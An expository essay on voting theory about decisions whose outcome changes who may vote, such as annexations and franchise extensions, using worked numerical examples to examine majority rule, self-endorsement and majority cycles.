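# Voting when the result decides who the voters are

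## How a vote can change its own electorate

Voting theory, a branch of social choice theory (the formal study of collective decisions), deals with how a group turns its members' preferences into a single result. Its models usually start with a list of voters and derive the result from their ballots, but some decisions change that list. Suppose a town votes on whether to annex a neighbouring village. If the annexation passes, the villagers become residents of the town and can vote on its taxes, its schools and any later proposal about the annexation itself. If it fails, they have no vote there. A majority of the present townspeople may therefore oppose a merger that a majority of the enlarged town would support.

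A club that votes on admissions is deciding who can vote in the future, and so is a parliament that votes on widening the franchise (the right to vote). Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026), in *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*, call such a vote a franchise election, and they observe that the members of a group are often "the ultimate arbiters of their own rules for inclusion and exclusion". In their model, the membership determines what the group decides, and members care about those decisions, so they come to have preferences about who else should be a member.

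### Majorities, cycles and the median voter

An option is anything the group could choose, such as a policy, a candidate or a tax rate. Each voter ranks the options, and theorists normally assume the ranking is complete (the voter can compare any two options) and transitive (a voter who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*). Under pairwise majority voting, the group compares the options two at a time, and *a* beats *b* if more voters prefer *a* to *b* than *b* to *a*. An option that beats every other option is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who advocated the method in 1785.

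There may be no such option. Condorcet's own example needs only three voters:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. This is a majority cycle, and it arises because a different pair of voters makes up the majority each time. The electorate is the same three people in all three comparisons. With a fixed electorate, a cycle needs at least three options, because if a majority prefers a to b, a majority of the same people cannot also prefer b to a.

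It is less clear how common cycles are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, if every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more likely as the number of voters or options grew, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Holliday and Pacuit note in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2021) that researchers have found cycles in some large elections but have not yet done enough work to know how prevalent they are.

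In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black identified a condition that rules out cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line, each voter has a favourite point on it, and each voter likes options less the further they lie from that point on either side. This means that nobody ranks the middle one of any three options last. Tax rates are the usual example. Suppose five townspeople want a local tax of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45 euros a month. The median voter, the one in the middle of the order, wants 20. Three of the five (those who want 10, 15 and 20) prefer 20 to any higher figure, and three (those who want 20, 30 and 45) prefer it to any lower one. So 20 is the Condorcet winner, and the argument works for any odd number of voters, whatever their favourite points. But Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that the conclusion fails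 once options differ in more than one dimension. They prove that in that case, under certain conditions on the spread of opinion, no rival can beat the average voter's favourite if winning requires 64 per cent of the vote.

The median depends on who is in the group. Suppose four villagers who want 35, 40, 40 and 50 euros join the five townspeople. The median of the nine is 35, so the Condorcet winner moves from 20 to 35 even though nobody has changed their mind. The three townspeople who want 10, 15 or 20 therefore have a reason to keep the villagers out, even if they have nothing against them. Lageschulte and Nishimura draw a corollary from Black's theorem. If opinion lies on one line, if the group always adopts its median member's favourite, and if members look only at the immediate effect of a change, then no proposal to alter the membership can win a majority of the present members. Any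 new membership would produce some point on the line, and the present median already beats every other point on it. The corollary applies to the people who hold the vote now and doesn't settle how the group of nine would judge the group of five.

### May's theorem and the list of voters it needs

The best-known procedural argument for majority rule is a theorem about two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that only one rule meets a handful of conditions that many people would want any fair vote to meet. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents, there are n voters, and voter i casts a vote vᵢ equal to 1 for the first option or −1 for the second. A rule f takes the whole list of votes, called a profile, and returns 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. The conditions are these:

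- Universal domain: f returns a result for every possible profile.
- Anonymity: if voters exchange votes among themselves, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, so that f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ).
- Positive responsiveness: if the first option is winning or tied, and some voters move towards it while nobody else changes, the first option wins (and likewise for the second).

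Majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all of these conditions. By anonymity, the result depends only on the number of votes on each side. If the two sides are equal, making everyone switch leaves those numbers, and therefore the result, unchanged. Neutrality also requires the switch to reverse the result, so the result must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, whichever side then gains a vote wins. An odd number of voters can't split equally, so suppose that a side with k + 1 votes against k fails to win. If everyone switches, that side has k votes and, by neutrality, wins or ties. If one voter then moves back to it, it has k + 1 votes and must win by positive responsiveness, which contradicts the supposition.

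Each familiar alternative to majority rule violates a condition. Unequal voting weights violate anonymity. A two-thirds requirement for changing the status quo violates neutrality, because the status quo wins by default. A two-thirds requirement for either side, with no decision otherwise, violates positive responsiveness.

Critics have disputed positive responsiveness more than any other condition. Krukowski (2023), in *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates*, surveys the substitutes. One, by Gerhard Woeginger, requires that if each voter is left out in turn and the results from the smaller groups are treated as votes, the outcome matches that of the full group. *Self-consistency of voting implies majority vote* (2018) starts from a related idea, that adding one voter who agrees with the group's choice must not change that choice. For more options,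 Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) showed in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* that majority rule is again the only possible rule if one adds several further conditions, including that voters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, and considers only kinds of preferences for which some rule can meet all the conditions.

None of this work settles who should be on the list. Anonymity concerns only exchanges of votes among the n people already on it. A town that excludes every villager can satisfy all of May's conditions, and so can the merged town. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an aggregation rule in the standard sense applies to a fixed set of individuals, so majority rule among two people is a different mathematical object from majority rule among three. May's theorem therefore gives townspeople a good reason to decide by majority among themselves, but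 no reason to count the town alone rather than the town and village together. If each option brings its own voters, there are two profiles, and the theorem offers no way to combine them.

### Electorates that vary, and electorates that result

Theorists have studied electorates of different sizes. In Holliday and Pacuit's framework, each election draws a finite set of voters from an infinite pool of possible voters, and the same rule must handle every such election. This lets them state conditions that cannot be stated for a fixed electorate, such as what should happen when a candidate's supporters join.

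The best-known problem of this kind is the no-show paradox, in which voters get a result they prefer by not voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates it with eleven voters and three candidates under plurality with a runoff (the top two candidates on first choices go through to a second round). Four voters rank the candidates A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; one ranks them C, A, B; and three rank them C, B, A. A and C each have four first choices and B has three, so B drops out, and C beats A by seven votes to four. If two of the four voters who rank A first stay at home, A has only two first choices and drops out, and B beats C by five to four. The two absentees prefer B to C, so they did better by not voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, every method that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one can produce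 this paradox.

In all such results, the theorist supplies the electorates, for example by applying the rule to an election with eleven voters and another with nine, then comparing the outcomes. The outcome doesn't determine the number of voters. In the annexation case, by contrast, the vote selects both a policy and the people who will vote afterwards.

This also distinguishes the subject from turnout. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) separates the electorate, everyone with the right to vote, from the smaller set of people who cast a ballot, and represents abstention by an empty vote. The two absentees in the no-show example belong to the electorate whether they vote or not. Likewise, half the town might ignore the annexation ballot and still keep its right to vote in the next one. Turnout can change who wins, but unlike annexation, it doesn't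 change who is entitled to vote.

Let E(x) be the electorate that exists if the group chooses option x. The electorate is outcome-dependent when E(x) differs between options. The prior electorate is everyone who has the right to vote before the decision. The union electorate is everyone who would be a voter under at least one of the options compared, and the common electorate is everyone who would be a voter under all of them. For two options x and y, these are E(x) ∪ E(y) and E(x) ∩ E(y), respectively.

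In the annexation case, several of these coincide. The town is the prior electorate, the common electorate and the electorate that follows a rejection, while the union electorate is the town plus the village. In a land swap, the prior, common and union electorates can all differ. Suppose the town has 100 voters, 20 of them in a harbour quarter, and considers trading that quarter for a village with 30 voters. If it rejects the swap, it still has 100 voters. If it accepts, it has 110, made up of the 80 who live outside the quarter and the 30 villagers. The prior electorate has 100 members, the union electorate 130 and the common electorate 80. The prior electorate also need not equal E(x) for any option on offer. If a club must choose between two new membership lists, each of which drops somebody, its electorate will change whichever list it chooses. In these cases, "the majority supports it"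 is incomplete unless it specifies the electorate, since 51 people are a majority of the town's 100 voters before the swap but a minority of the 110 after it.

### Four channels

A decision can change the electorate by legally altering who may vote, by leading people to move in or out, by affecting who is born, or by changing who is affected by its consequences. One decision may do several of these at once. If a town votes to annex a village, for example, the villagers become voters in the town, and the higher taxes that follow may drive some of the original townspeople away.

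The oldest way a vote can change its own electorate is by legally admitting or excluding voters. When a parliament elected by landowners gives tenants the vote, it changes who will elect the next parliament. So does a parliament that strikes tenants off the roll. Why an elite would dilute its own power by extending the vote is an old puzzle, and Lageschulte and Nishimura list the main explanations: to head off a revolt, to gain ground in bargaining within the elite over public goods, or to gain an advantage within the elite as a country industrialises.

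People also join and leave groups by choice. A housing cooperative might vote to double its monthly charge to build a gym. The decision itself takes away no one's right to vote, but members who cannot pay, or who do not want a gym, sell their homes, and people who do want one buy in. Support for the gym is then likely to be higher at the next general meeting than at the one that approved it. Lageschulte and Nishimura cite research on which decision rules keep a group consistent when its members are free to leave.

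The result of a vote can determine whether some future voters are ever born. If an island community votes for generous support for young couples who want children, its electorate in twenty years will include adults who would otherwise never have been born. E(x) needs a date here, because the roll on the day after the vote is the same either way. This case also differs from annexation, where the villagers exist whether or not the town annexes them and can be asked what they would prefer. If the island rejects the measure, the additional people never exist and so can't be asked.

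The last channel works only where the right to vote depends on being affected. The all-affected principle would make it so, since it holds that all and only those relevantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. Suppose a region gives a vote on each new road to the people whom the road will affect once built, and a motorway can run either through the valley or along the coast. The valley's residents would make up most of one route's electorate and the coast's residents most of the other's, even if nobody moved house or changed citizenship. To draw up the roll, officials would have to know which route had won before the vote was held.

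## Two options: when the resulting voters endorse or reject the result

One way to judge a vote that changes its own electorate is to consult the people who can vote afterwards. Let E(x) be the electorate that results from outcome x. Then x is self-endorsing if no majority of E(x) prefers another available option to x. A majority here means more people on one side than on the other, so x still passes if E(x) splits evenly. With two options, x and y, x fails if more members of E(x) prefer y than prefer x, and y fails if more members of E(y) prefer x than prefer y. Lageschulte and Nishimura apply the same test to membership lists, calling a group franchise stable if no other list would win a majority among its present members.

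If both options leave the electorate as it is, the two counts are identical. The majority's choice passes and the other option fails, or the vote ties and both pass, so the test adds nothing to an ordinary vote. If E(x) and E(y) differ, four patterns are possible, and a town of 100 voters deciding whether to annex a village of 50 can produce all of them. The town's voters alone judge rejection, since they would remain the whole electorate, while the voters of both town and village judge annexation.

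| Town, for–against annexation | Village, for–against | Both together | Annexation self-endorsing? | Rejection self-endorsing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 50–0 | 110–40 | Yes | No |
| 40–60 | 0–50 | 40–110 | No | Yes |
| 60–40 | 0–50 | 60–90 | No | No |
| 40–60 | 50–0 | 90–60 | Yes | Yes |

### An annexation that its own voters would undo

Suppose 60 of the town's 100 voters want to annex the village for its reservoir, while the other 40 and all 50 villagers oppose it. Only the town votes, so the annexation passes. The villagers can now vote, and somebody proposes undoing the merger. The 40 townspeople who opposed it join the 50 villagers, and the proposal passes by 90 to 60. The village leaves, and the town is back to its original 100 voters. Sixty of them still want the reservoir, so the next vote annexes the village again. If everyone keeps the same preferences, votes only on the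 question at hand and loses nothing by reversing the last result, the two outcomes alternate for ever.

The same 60 people always support annexation and the same 90 always oppose it, but 50 of those 90 can vote only while the village belongs to the town. This makes a majority cycle possible with just two options, whereas a cycle with a fixed electorate needs at least three.

Annexation can fail the test even if some villagers support it. The town favours it by 20 votes, so it fails if the village opposes it by more than 20. If 36 villagers oppose annexation and 14 support it, the enlarged electorate rejects it by 76 votes to 74.

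The reservoir does matter, however, because townspeople who cared only about a tax set at their median would never vote to change their own membership, by Lageschulte and Nishimura's corollary to Black's theorem. They must want something else from the village, or disagree about more than one thing. Lageschulte and Nishimura construct an example of the second kind, in which each person's opinion is a point on a plane and people prefer policies closer to their own point. Group A's three members are at (1, 2√3), (1, −2√3) and (−5, 0), the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the group's policy is the triangle's centre, (−1, 0). Group B is the mirror image of A, with its policy at (1, 0). The first two members of A are 4 units from their own group's policy but only about 3.5 from B's, so they outvote the third and give B the franchise. Two of B's three members then vote to give it back. The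 two groups have no members in common, so a majority votes away its own right to vote.

### Why no voting rule can always pass the test

Even with two options, no voting rule can always select a self-endorsing outcome, meaning one that the resulting electorate prefers. In the reservoir case, a rule must return either annexation or rejection. Annexation creates an electorate that prefers rejection by 90 to 60, while rejection leaves in place an electorate that prefers annexation by 60 to 40.

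The argument holds however the rule works. A two-thirds threshold, a lottery, a double majority (separate majorities in town and village) or an adviser who knows everyone's preferences would all have to produce one of the same two outcomes. The argument doesn't depend on the number of voters either. Suppose a family fund needs a sole trustee, who will have the only vote on its affairs. The candidates are Anna and Ben, and each would rather the other did it. Whichever of them becomes trustee will be the entire electorate and will prefer the other outcome.

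Changing the options or the rules can help. The town might offer to rent the reservoir, a third option that both electorates may prefer, though with three options a majority cycle can also arise in other ways. Or it might make annexation irreversible. That would stop the alternation, but the resulting electorate would still prefer, by 90 votes to 60, that the annexation had never happened.

### When both results pass

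Now suppose the townspeople oppose annexation by 60 to 40 and all 50 villagers want it. The town votes no and remains the whole electorate, so no majority wants to reopen the question. But if the annexation had happened anyway, through a royal decree or a miscount, the enlarged electorate would have voted 90 to 60 to keep it. The same 150 people, with the same preferences, would keep whichever arrangement came first. Both outcomes are self-endorsing, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

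Breaking the deadlock by comparing the two majorities' margins would favour enlargement regardless of how strongly anyone supported it, because a larger electorate turns the same percentage into a larger margin. In this example, 60 per cent of the town's 100 voters back rejection, and 60 per cent of the 150 voters in the enlarged town back annexation. The shares are equal, but the margin is 20 votes for rejection and 30 for annexation.

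Often, each option is endorsed by the voters it would produce, so both pass the test. Take the five townspeople whose median preferred tax is 20 euros and the four villagers whose arrival would raise the median to 35. The five prefer 20 to 35 by three votes to two and so would keep the villagers out, while all nine together prefer 35 to 20 by six to three and so would keep them in. Wherever the corollary from Lageschulte and Nishimura holds, it holds for every group, so every possible membership list is endorsed by its own members and the test rules none of them out.

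Some decisions remove voters as well as adding them. To cover these cases, let c be the margin for x over y among people who would be voters under either option, a the same margin among those who would be voters only under x, and b the same margin among those who would be voters only under y. A negative margin means that more people in that group prefer y. Then x passes if c + a ≥ 0, and y passes if c + b ≤ 0. Both pass when b ≤ −c ≤ a, and neither passes when a < −c < b. Roughly, both pass when each option brings in its own supporters, and neither does when each brings in its own opponents.

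In the land swap, for example, the town trades its harbour quarter for a village. Suppose the 80 people who stay in the town either way favour the swap by 44 to 36, the 20 harbour residents oppose it by 15 to 5, and all 30 villagers want it. Then c = 8, a = 30 and b = −10. The present town rejects the swap by 51 to 49, but the town created by the swap would approve it by 74 to 36.

### Leaving the decision to the town

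In practice the prior electorate usually decides, so here the town votes and the villagers do not. This rule meets all of May's conditions for the 100 townspeople but violates anonymity for the union electorate of 150.

Suppose the town opposes annexation by 60 to 40 and every villager wants it. Across all 150 people, 90 are in favour and 60 against, and the town's vote rejects annexation. Now suppose eleven villagers swap votes with eleven townspeople who are against. The totals are still 90 and 60, but the town now favours annexation by 51 to 49, so the result flips. The only change is in who holds which opinion, and anonymity requires that this not affect the result.

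The rule also violates positive responsiveness, which in May's formulation lets any single voter break a tie. If the town splits 50–50, a villager who switches from no to yes should decide the result, but the villager's vote has no weight, so the tie remains. The town could fix this by counting the villagers' votes whenever its own vote is tied. The rule would still violate anonymity, because a villager's vote would count for less than a townsperson's.

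There can be good reasons for a rule to break one of May's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury, where the presumption of innocence may justify departing from neutrality by treating the two verdicts unequally. The town's natural reason for departing from anonymity is that the villagers aren't members, but the vote is about whether they should be, so this reason counts only if there are grounds apart from the vote for respecting the existing boundary.

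### How many newcomers make an unpopular option self-endorsing

Suppose n existing voters are considering an option that only a share p of them supports, with p below one half. The option would bring in m new voters, of whom a share q, above one half, supports it. Everyone votes and nobody is indifferent. In the enlarged electorate, pn + qm people are in favour and (1 − p)n + (1 − q)m are against. The option has a majority when

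pn + qm > (1 − p)n + (1 − q)m.

Collecting the terms in m on one side gives (2q − 1)m > (1 − 2p)n, and therefore

m > (1 − 2p)n / (2q − 1).

The numerator is the option's losing margin among the existing voters, and the denominator is the average net gain from each newcomer. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.3, the option starts 400 votes behind, at 300 to 700. If every newcomer supports it (q = 1), it needs more than 400 of them to win a majority, since 401 make the count 701 to 700. Exactly 400 produce a tie, which is still enough to pass the test. If q = 0.9, each newcomer adds a net 0.8 votes on average, so the option needs more than 400/0.8 = 500 newcomers.

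Here is the number that newcomers must exceed, for an existing electorate of 1,000:

| Existing voters in favour | All newcomers in favour | 90% in favour | 60% in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100 | 125 | 500 |
| 30% | 400 | 500 | 2,000 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,250 | 5,000 |

Even an option that no existing voter wants can become self-endorsing if it brings in enough supporters. If 30 per cent of 1,000 existing voters support an option, 401 unanimous newcomers are enough to give it a majority, though they would make up only about 29 per cent of the enlarged electorate. The number needed rises steeply as the newcomers' opinions approach an even split, so an option gains little from a group of newcomers that only narrowly favours it.

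In both annexation cases, the town's majority was 20 votes, so any village with more than 20 residents could overturn it by voting unanimously the other way. The village in these cases had 50 residents.

### Does later approval justify a decision?

Even if an option passes the test, we can still ask whether that gives anyone a reason to choose it. Philosophers have studied a close parallel in individual lives, where a choice can change the values of the person who later judges it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case where later approval seems a good guide. Someone torn between working on a paper and going to the cinema realises that tomorrow she will be glad to have worked, and concludes that she should work. Her later gladness is a useful guide because being glad of a choice is usually evidence that it was the better one.

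The argument has more force when the people concerned can't be consulted beforehand. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) discusses Gerald Dworkin's defence of parental authority, on which parents bet that their children will one day see the wisdom of the restrictions. Howard finds this idea attractive partly because it ties parents to the child's own eventual attitudes instead of an outside standard of what is good for the child, about which people may reasonably disagree. A similar case for later approval exists in politics, where the founders of a state have no earlier electorate to authorise them. *Paradoxes of Constitutional Democracy* (Olson 2007) describes a regress in which a democratic founding needs a legitimate procedure, which needs an earlier procedure to make it legitimate, and so on. If later approval counted for nothing, it is hard to see how any founding could be legitimate.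 Jürgen Habermas therefore looks to the democratic process that a constitution sets up to make up for the missing legitimacy over time. *The Logic of Legitimacy* defends this view in outline, with modifications.

Olson doubts that this works, because a constitution keeps changing and nobody can judge its legitimacy today from projections of what it will become. The individual cases raise a more direct difficulty. In Harman's central example, parents are deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decline, the child will probably grow up to value a life shaped by deafness, and the parents will be glad of their choice. If they accept, the parents and child will probably be glad of that instead. "We'll be glad we did it" therefore supports two incompatible decisions, just as the voters of the enlarged town and those of the original town each approve of the town they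 have.

Harman argues that the parents can still go wrong in such a case, and gives the example of a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child. If she has the child, she will love it and be glad she had it, and if she waits, she will be glad she waited. Harman argues that it would still be unreasonable not to wait, because the later preference for having had the child rests on love for that particular child, a reason she doesn't yet have at fourteen. By the same argument, annexation and rejection may not both be acceptable, even though each would win approval afterwards.

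Howard thinks it is a mistake to look only at the attitudes that follow from one option. An old circus clown once explained on television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and he was grateful for it. His gratitude is a poor defence of his father, who had closed off most other lives and left him to make the best of what remained. Howard therefore compares the attitudes that each option would produce. A choice is justified if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Regret isn't always necessary, though. The clown would presumably also have been glad if his father had left his legs alone, and with better reason. Gratitude for broken legs may be only a way of coping with a narrowed life, so his attitudes still favour leaving his legs alone.

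In voting, gladness paired with regret corresponds to the case where E(x) approves of x and E(y) would also have preferred x, so only x passes. Howard also describes someone who would be sorry either way. Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. The town with the reservoir is in the same position. Howard concludes that when people would be glad either way, or sorry either way, and would be equally reasonable in each case, the decision has to rest on grounds other than their future attitudes.

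Another objection is that the change being approved may itself have produced the approval. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who forces a patient to undergo a treatment that replaces her philosophical beliefs, after which she endorses both the new beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard considers this too hasty, because every value has causes and the patient may have good reasons of her own for the new beliefs. Bernard Williams raised a similar worry about politics. His principle, as Aytac (2022) summarises it in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, is that people's acceptance of a justification for power shouldn't be a product of that same power. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, gives the corresponding test, which is whether the governed would still accept their rulers' legitimacy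 if they were not subject to force. Aytac argues that the principle fits badly with Williams's wider aim of deriving political norms from political practice.

This objection is weaker against the annexation than against the psychiatrist, because the villagers wanted to join before anyone gave them a vote, so nobody manufactured their opinion. But the annexation is worse in another respect, because the town's 60 opponents never change their minds. Rawls's patient does change hers, and Dworkin bets on the consent of the same child whom the parents overrule. In the town, the majority turns against the opponents because 50 other people have joined the count, and the villagers' approval can't substitute for theirs. People in power who can't change voters' minds may still be able to change who votes. In the extreme case, a group gives one member all the votes and adopts whatever that member wants.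 Lageschulte and Nishimura point out that such an electorate is always stable, so this kind of dictatorship passes the self-endorsement test.

Later approval is a better reason to let a decision stand than to make it in the first place. Once the villagers have belonged to the town for twenty years, expelling them would take away votes they already have, against the wishes of a 90 to 60 majority. That is a serious reason to leave the merger alone, even though the same 90 votes would not have been a sufficient reason to impose it on the town. This difference gives a council that favours annexation an incentive to act first and hold the referendum afterwards.

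## Three or more options: majority cycles caused by changing electorates

A town that could annex any one of several villages, or none, has more than two options, and majority rule compares them in pairs. If each option would produce a different electorate, someone must first decide whose votes count in each comparison. The self-endorsement test avoids this question, but several options may pass it, or none, so a group that needs a single winner must compare the options some other way.

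Single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles as long as the same people vote on every pair of options. According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), an odd number of voters with such preferences always produces a transitive majority relation (the list of which options beat which), and that relation is itself single-peaked along the same line. With an even number of voters, c can tie with a and a can tie with b even though b beats c, but outright majorities still never form a cycle.

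### Counting only the voters whom both options share

One way to compare two options is to ask only their common electorate, so that neither can win by bringing in its own supporters. Suppose three neighbours are setting up a shared garden and must choose between three charters, with a low annual fee under a, a middling one under b and a high one under c. Each charter gives a vote to only two of the three. (The numbers in this example and those below are invented, and the results can be checked by hand.)

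| Neighbour | Ranking | Vote under a? | Vote under b? | Vote under c? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | b, c, a | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | c, b, a | Yes | No | Yes |

Only neighbour 1 would have a vote under both a and b, so neighbour 1 alone decides between them and picks a. Neighbour 2 alone decides between b and c and picks b. Neighbour 3 alone decides between c and a and picks c. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

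Yet these preferences are single-peaked, because nobody ranks the middling fee last. If all three neighbours voted on every pair, b would beat both a and c by two votes to one. The cycle appears because each comparison leaves out a different two people. Self-endorsement doesn't decide between the charters either, because none would lose a vote among its own two members, so all three pass.

Incomplete ballots can also cause majority cycles, since ignoring neighbour 3's opinion on a and b has the same effect on the count as a ballot that leaves that comparison blank. Theorists call a set of incomplete ballots possibly single-peaked if the gaps can be filled in to make the set single-peaked. *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (2016) notes that the majority relation for such ballots can be intransitive. It also cites an example by Cantala, for a related kind of preference, in which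 every option loses to some other option. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) gives fast algorithms for checking whether a set of ballots is possibly single-peaked, but a set that passes may still produce a majority cycle.

### Counting everyone who would vote under either option

The obvious alternative is to decide between each pair of charters by a vote of their union electorate, which is everyone who would have a vote under either one. Suppose the garden has six neighbours. One would have a vote only under a, three only under b and two only under c. The four with a vote under a or b rank the charters a, b, c from best to worst, and the two with a vote under c rank them b, c, a.

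| Comparison | Number voting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 + 3 = 4 | a wins 4–0 |
| b and c | 3 + 2 = 5 | b wins 5–0 |
| c and a | 2 + 1 = 3 | c wins 2–1 |

This is another cycle, although a would beat each of the others by 4 votes to 2 if all six people voted on every pair. The preferences are again single-peaked, with only two different rankings. In a fixed electorate, two rankings can never produce a cycle, because the majority on every pair agrees with the more common one. Here c beats a only because the three people who would have a vote under b don't vote on that pair. All three prefer a to c.

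Voting theorists have devised methods for picking a winner from a cycle. Holliday and Pacuit recommend Split Cycle, which discards the win with the smallest margin in each cycle. An option is defeated if any other option still has a win over it. With the six neighbours, the method discards c's win over a. This leaves a undefeated, which matches the result of a vote of all six. With the three neighbours, every win is by one vote, so the method discards them all and doesn't produce a single winner.

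Split Cycle can also choose badly. In an example with the same two rankings, three people have a vote only under a, one only under b and five only under c. The first four rank the charters a, b, c, and the last five rank them b, c, a. Now a beats b by 4–0, b beats c by 6–0 and c beats a by 5–3. Split Cycle discards the 5–3 win and leaves a undefeated, even though five of the nine neighbours rank b first and a last. Holliday and Pacuit devised the method for elections in which the same people vote in every comparison. In the garden, four people vote in the first comparison, six in the second and eight in the third, so a larger margin is not a reliable sign of stronger support.

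### Requiring a majority in both resulting electorates

A stricter rule would let x beat y only if a majority of E(x) and a majority of E(y) both prefer x. This breaks the six neighbours' cycle. Charter a still beats b, and b still beats c, but the voter a would add and the two voters c would add disagree about a and c. Neither of those charters therefore beats the other, and a remains undefeated.

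This rule can't produce a cycle among three options if preferences are single-peaked. Suppose a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. Majorities of E(a) would then prefer c to a and a to b, so E(a)'s majority ranking would put b last. By the same reasoning, E(b) would put c last and E(c) would put a last. One of the three options lies between the others on the line, so one of the electorates would put the middle option last. This is impossible because each electorate's majority relation is also single-peaked.

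With four options the protection disappears. Suppose four charters have fees that rise from w to x to y to z, and each would give the vote to one person:

| Charter | Ranking of the person it gives the vote to |
|---|---|
| w | x, w, y, z |
| x | z, y, x, w |
| y | w, x, y, z |
| z | y, z, x, w |

Each ranking is single-peaked, but x beats w, w beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Both of the people concerned agree in each comparison. The rule also leaves many pairs undecided. In the reservoir case, the town wants the annexation and the enlarged town does not, so neither option beats the other and the town needs another rule to decide the outcome.

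### One electorate for the whole ballot

The cycles among single-peaked voters all arise because the electorate changes between comparisons. A group can prevent them by using one voter roll for the whole ballot. The roll includes everyone who would be a voter under at least one option, and everyone on it votes on every pair. The six neighbours would then choose a. But who votes on x and y would depend on what else is on the ballot.

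Suppose 100 people would have the vote under either x or y, and they prefer x by 55 to 45. A third option, z, is then added, which would give the vote to 20 more people. All 20 prefer y to x, and all 120 rank z last. With z on the ballot, the electorate grows to 120 and y beats x by 65 to 55, although nobody has changed their mind.

This conflicts with Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The condition requires the social comparison of two alternatives to depend on individual preferences "among only that pair", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* puts it. Arrow proved that, except in the simplest cases, no procedure satisfies this condition together with a few other modest ones. Majority voting by a fixed electorate satisfies it but can produce cycles.

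A defender of the single roll could reply that the condition still holds because the 20 newcomers weren't voters before. *Self-consistency of voting implies majority vote* points out that Arrow stated his conditions for a given set of voters. But the 20 already preferred y to x before anyone proposed z. If we describe the situation as a choice by 120 people, some of whom the rules count only when z is available, the result for x and y changes while everyone's preferences stay the same.

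The same fault appears when we test the example against conditions on how a choice should respond to adding or removing candidates. One such condition is binary expansion consistency, which Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) study in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*. If a candidate wins in some field and would also beat a newcomer head to head, the candidate must still win when the newcomer joins. The example violates this condition because x wins against y and would beat z, but loses when all three are on the ballot.

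The example also violates contraction consistency, which requires a winner to keep winning when other options are removed. Here y wins among the three options but loses when z is withdrawn. This violation is less damaging because, as Holliday and colleagues show, every method that treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike and follows the majority between two candidates also violates contraction consistency in Condorcet's three-voter cycle. Binary expansion consistency is a fairer test because several methods for fixed electorates pass it.

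In ordinary elections, candidates who upset a result in this way are called spoilers. Holliday and Pacuit give the example of the 2000 US presidential election in Florida. A majority probably preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, but Bush won under plurality voting because some of that majority voted for Ralph Nader. A spoiler of this kind has to attract votes, and a candidate whom everyone ranked last would attract none. Option z has no supporters, but it changes the result by changing who votes.

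This gives considerable power to whoever sets the ballot. Since x leads by ten votes, adding any hopeless option that brings in eleven people who prefer y is enough to defeat x. The supporters of x could respond by adding another hopeless option that brings in 40 people who prefer x, and x would then win by 95 to 65. The town could ban any option that everyone ranks last, but the ban would not apply to z if even one newcomer liked it.

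Restricting the roll to people who would be voters under every option on the ballot has a matching weakness. An opponent of x could defeat it among the original 100 by adding an option that would take the vote away from eleven of x's supporters. Those eleven would drop off the roll, and y would win by 45 to 44. The roll may even be empty, as it is for the three neighbours, because none of them would have a vote under all three charters.

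Using the prior electorate avoids both problems, because its membership depends neither on which pair of options is being compared nor on the other options on the ballot. But as in the annexation case, people who would become voters because of the decision have no say in it.

### Scoring each option by its own voters' approval

A group could avoid comparing options in pairs by estimating, for each option x, what share of E(x) would approve of x, and then choosing the option with the highest share. Since each option receives a single number, the ranking can't contain a cycle. If people judge each option by a fixed standard, adding z also doesn't change the scores of x and y.

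But this method favours small, contented electorates. If 95 per cent of a club's 1,000 members approve of its present rules, those rules lose to a proposal to give control of the club to three friends who all approve of the proposal. If 60 of a town's 100 voters approve of its policy, the town could raise the policy's score to 100 per cent by removing the other 40 from the roll. A dictatorship also scores 100 per cent if the dictator approves of it, so this method favours such dictatorships, whereas the self-endorsement test only permits them.

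It can even choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose E(y) has ten members, all of whom prefer y to x, and E(x) contains only one of them. That person approves of both options. Eight of the others approve of y, while the tenth disapproves of y and would dislike x even more. Then x wins, with 100 per cent approval to y's 90. The tenth person's stronger objection to x doesn't count because that person would have no vote under x.

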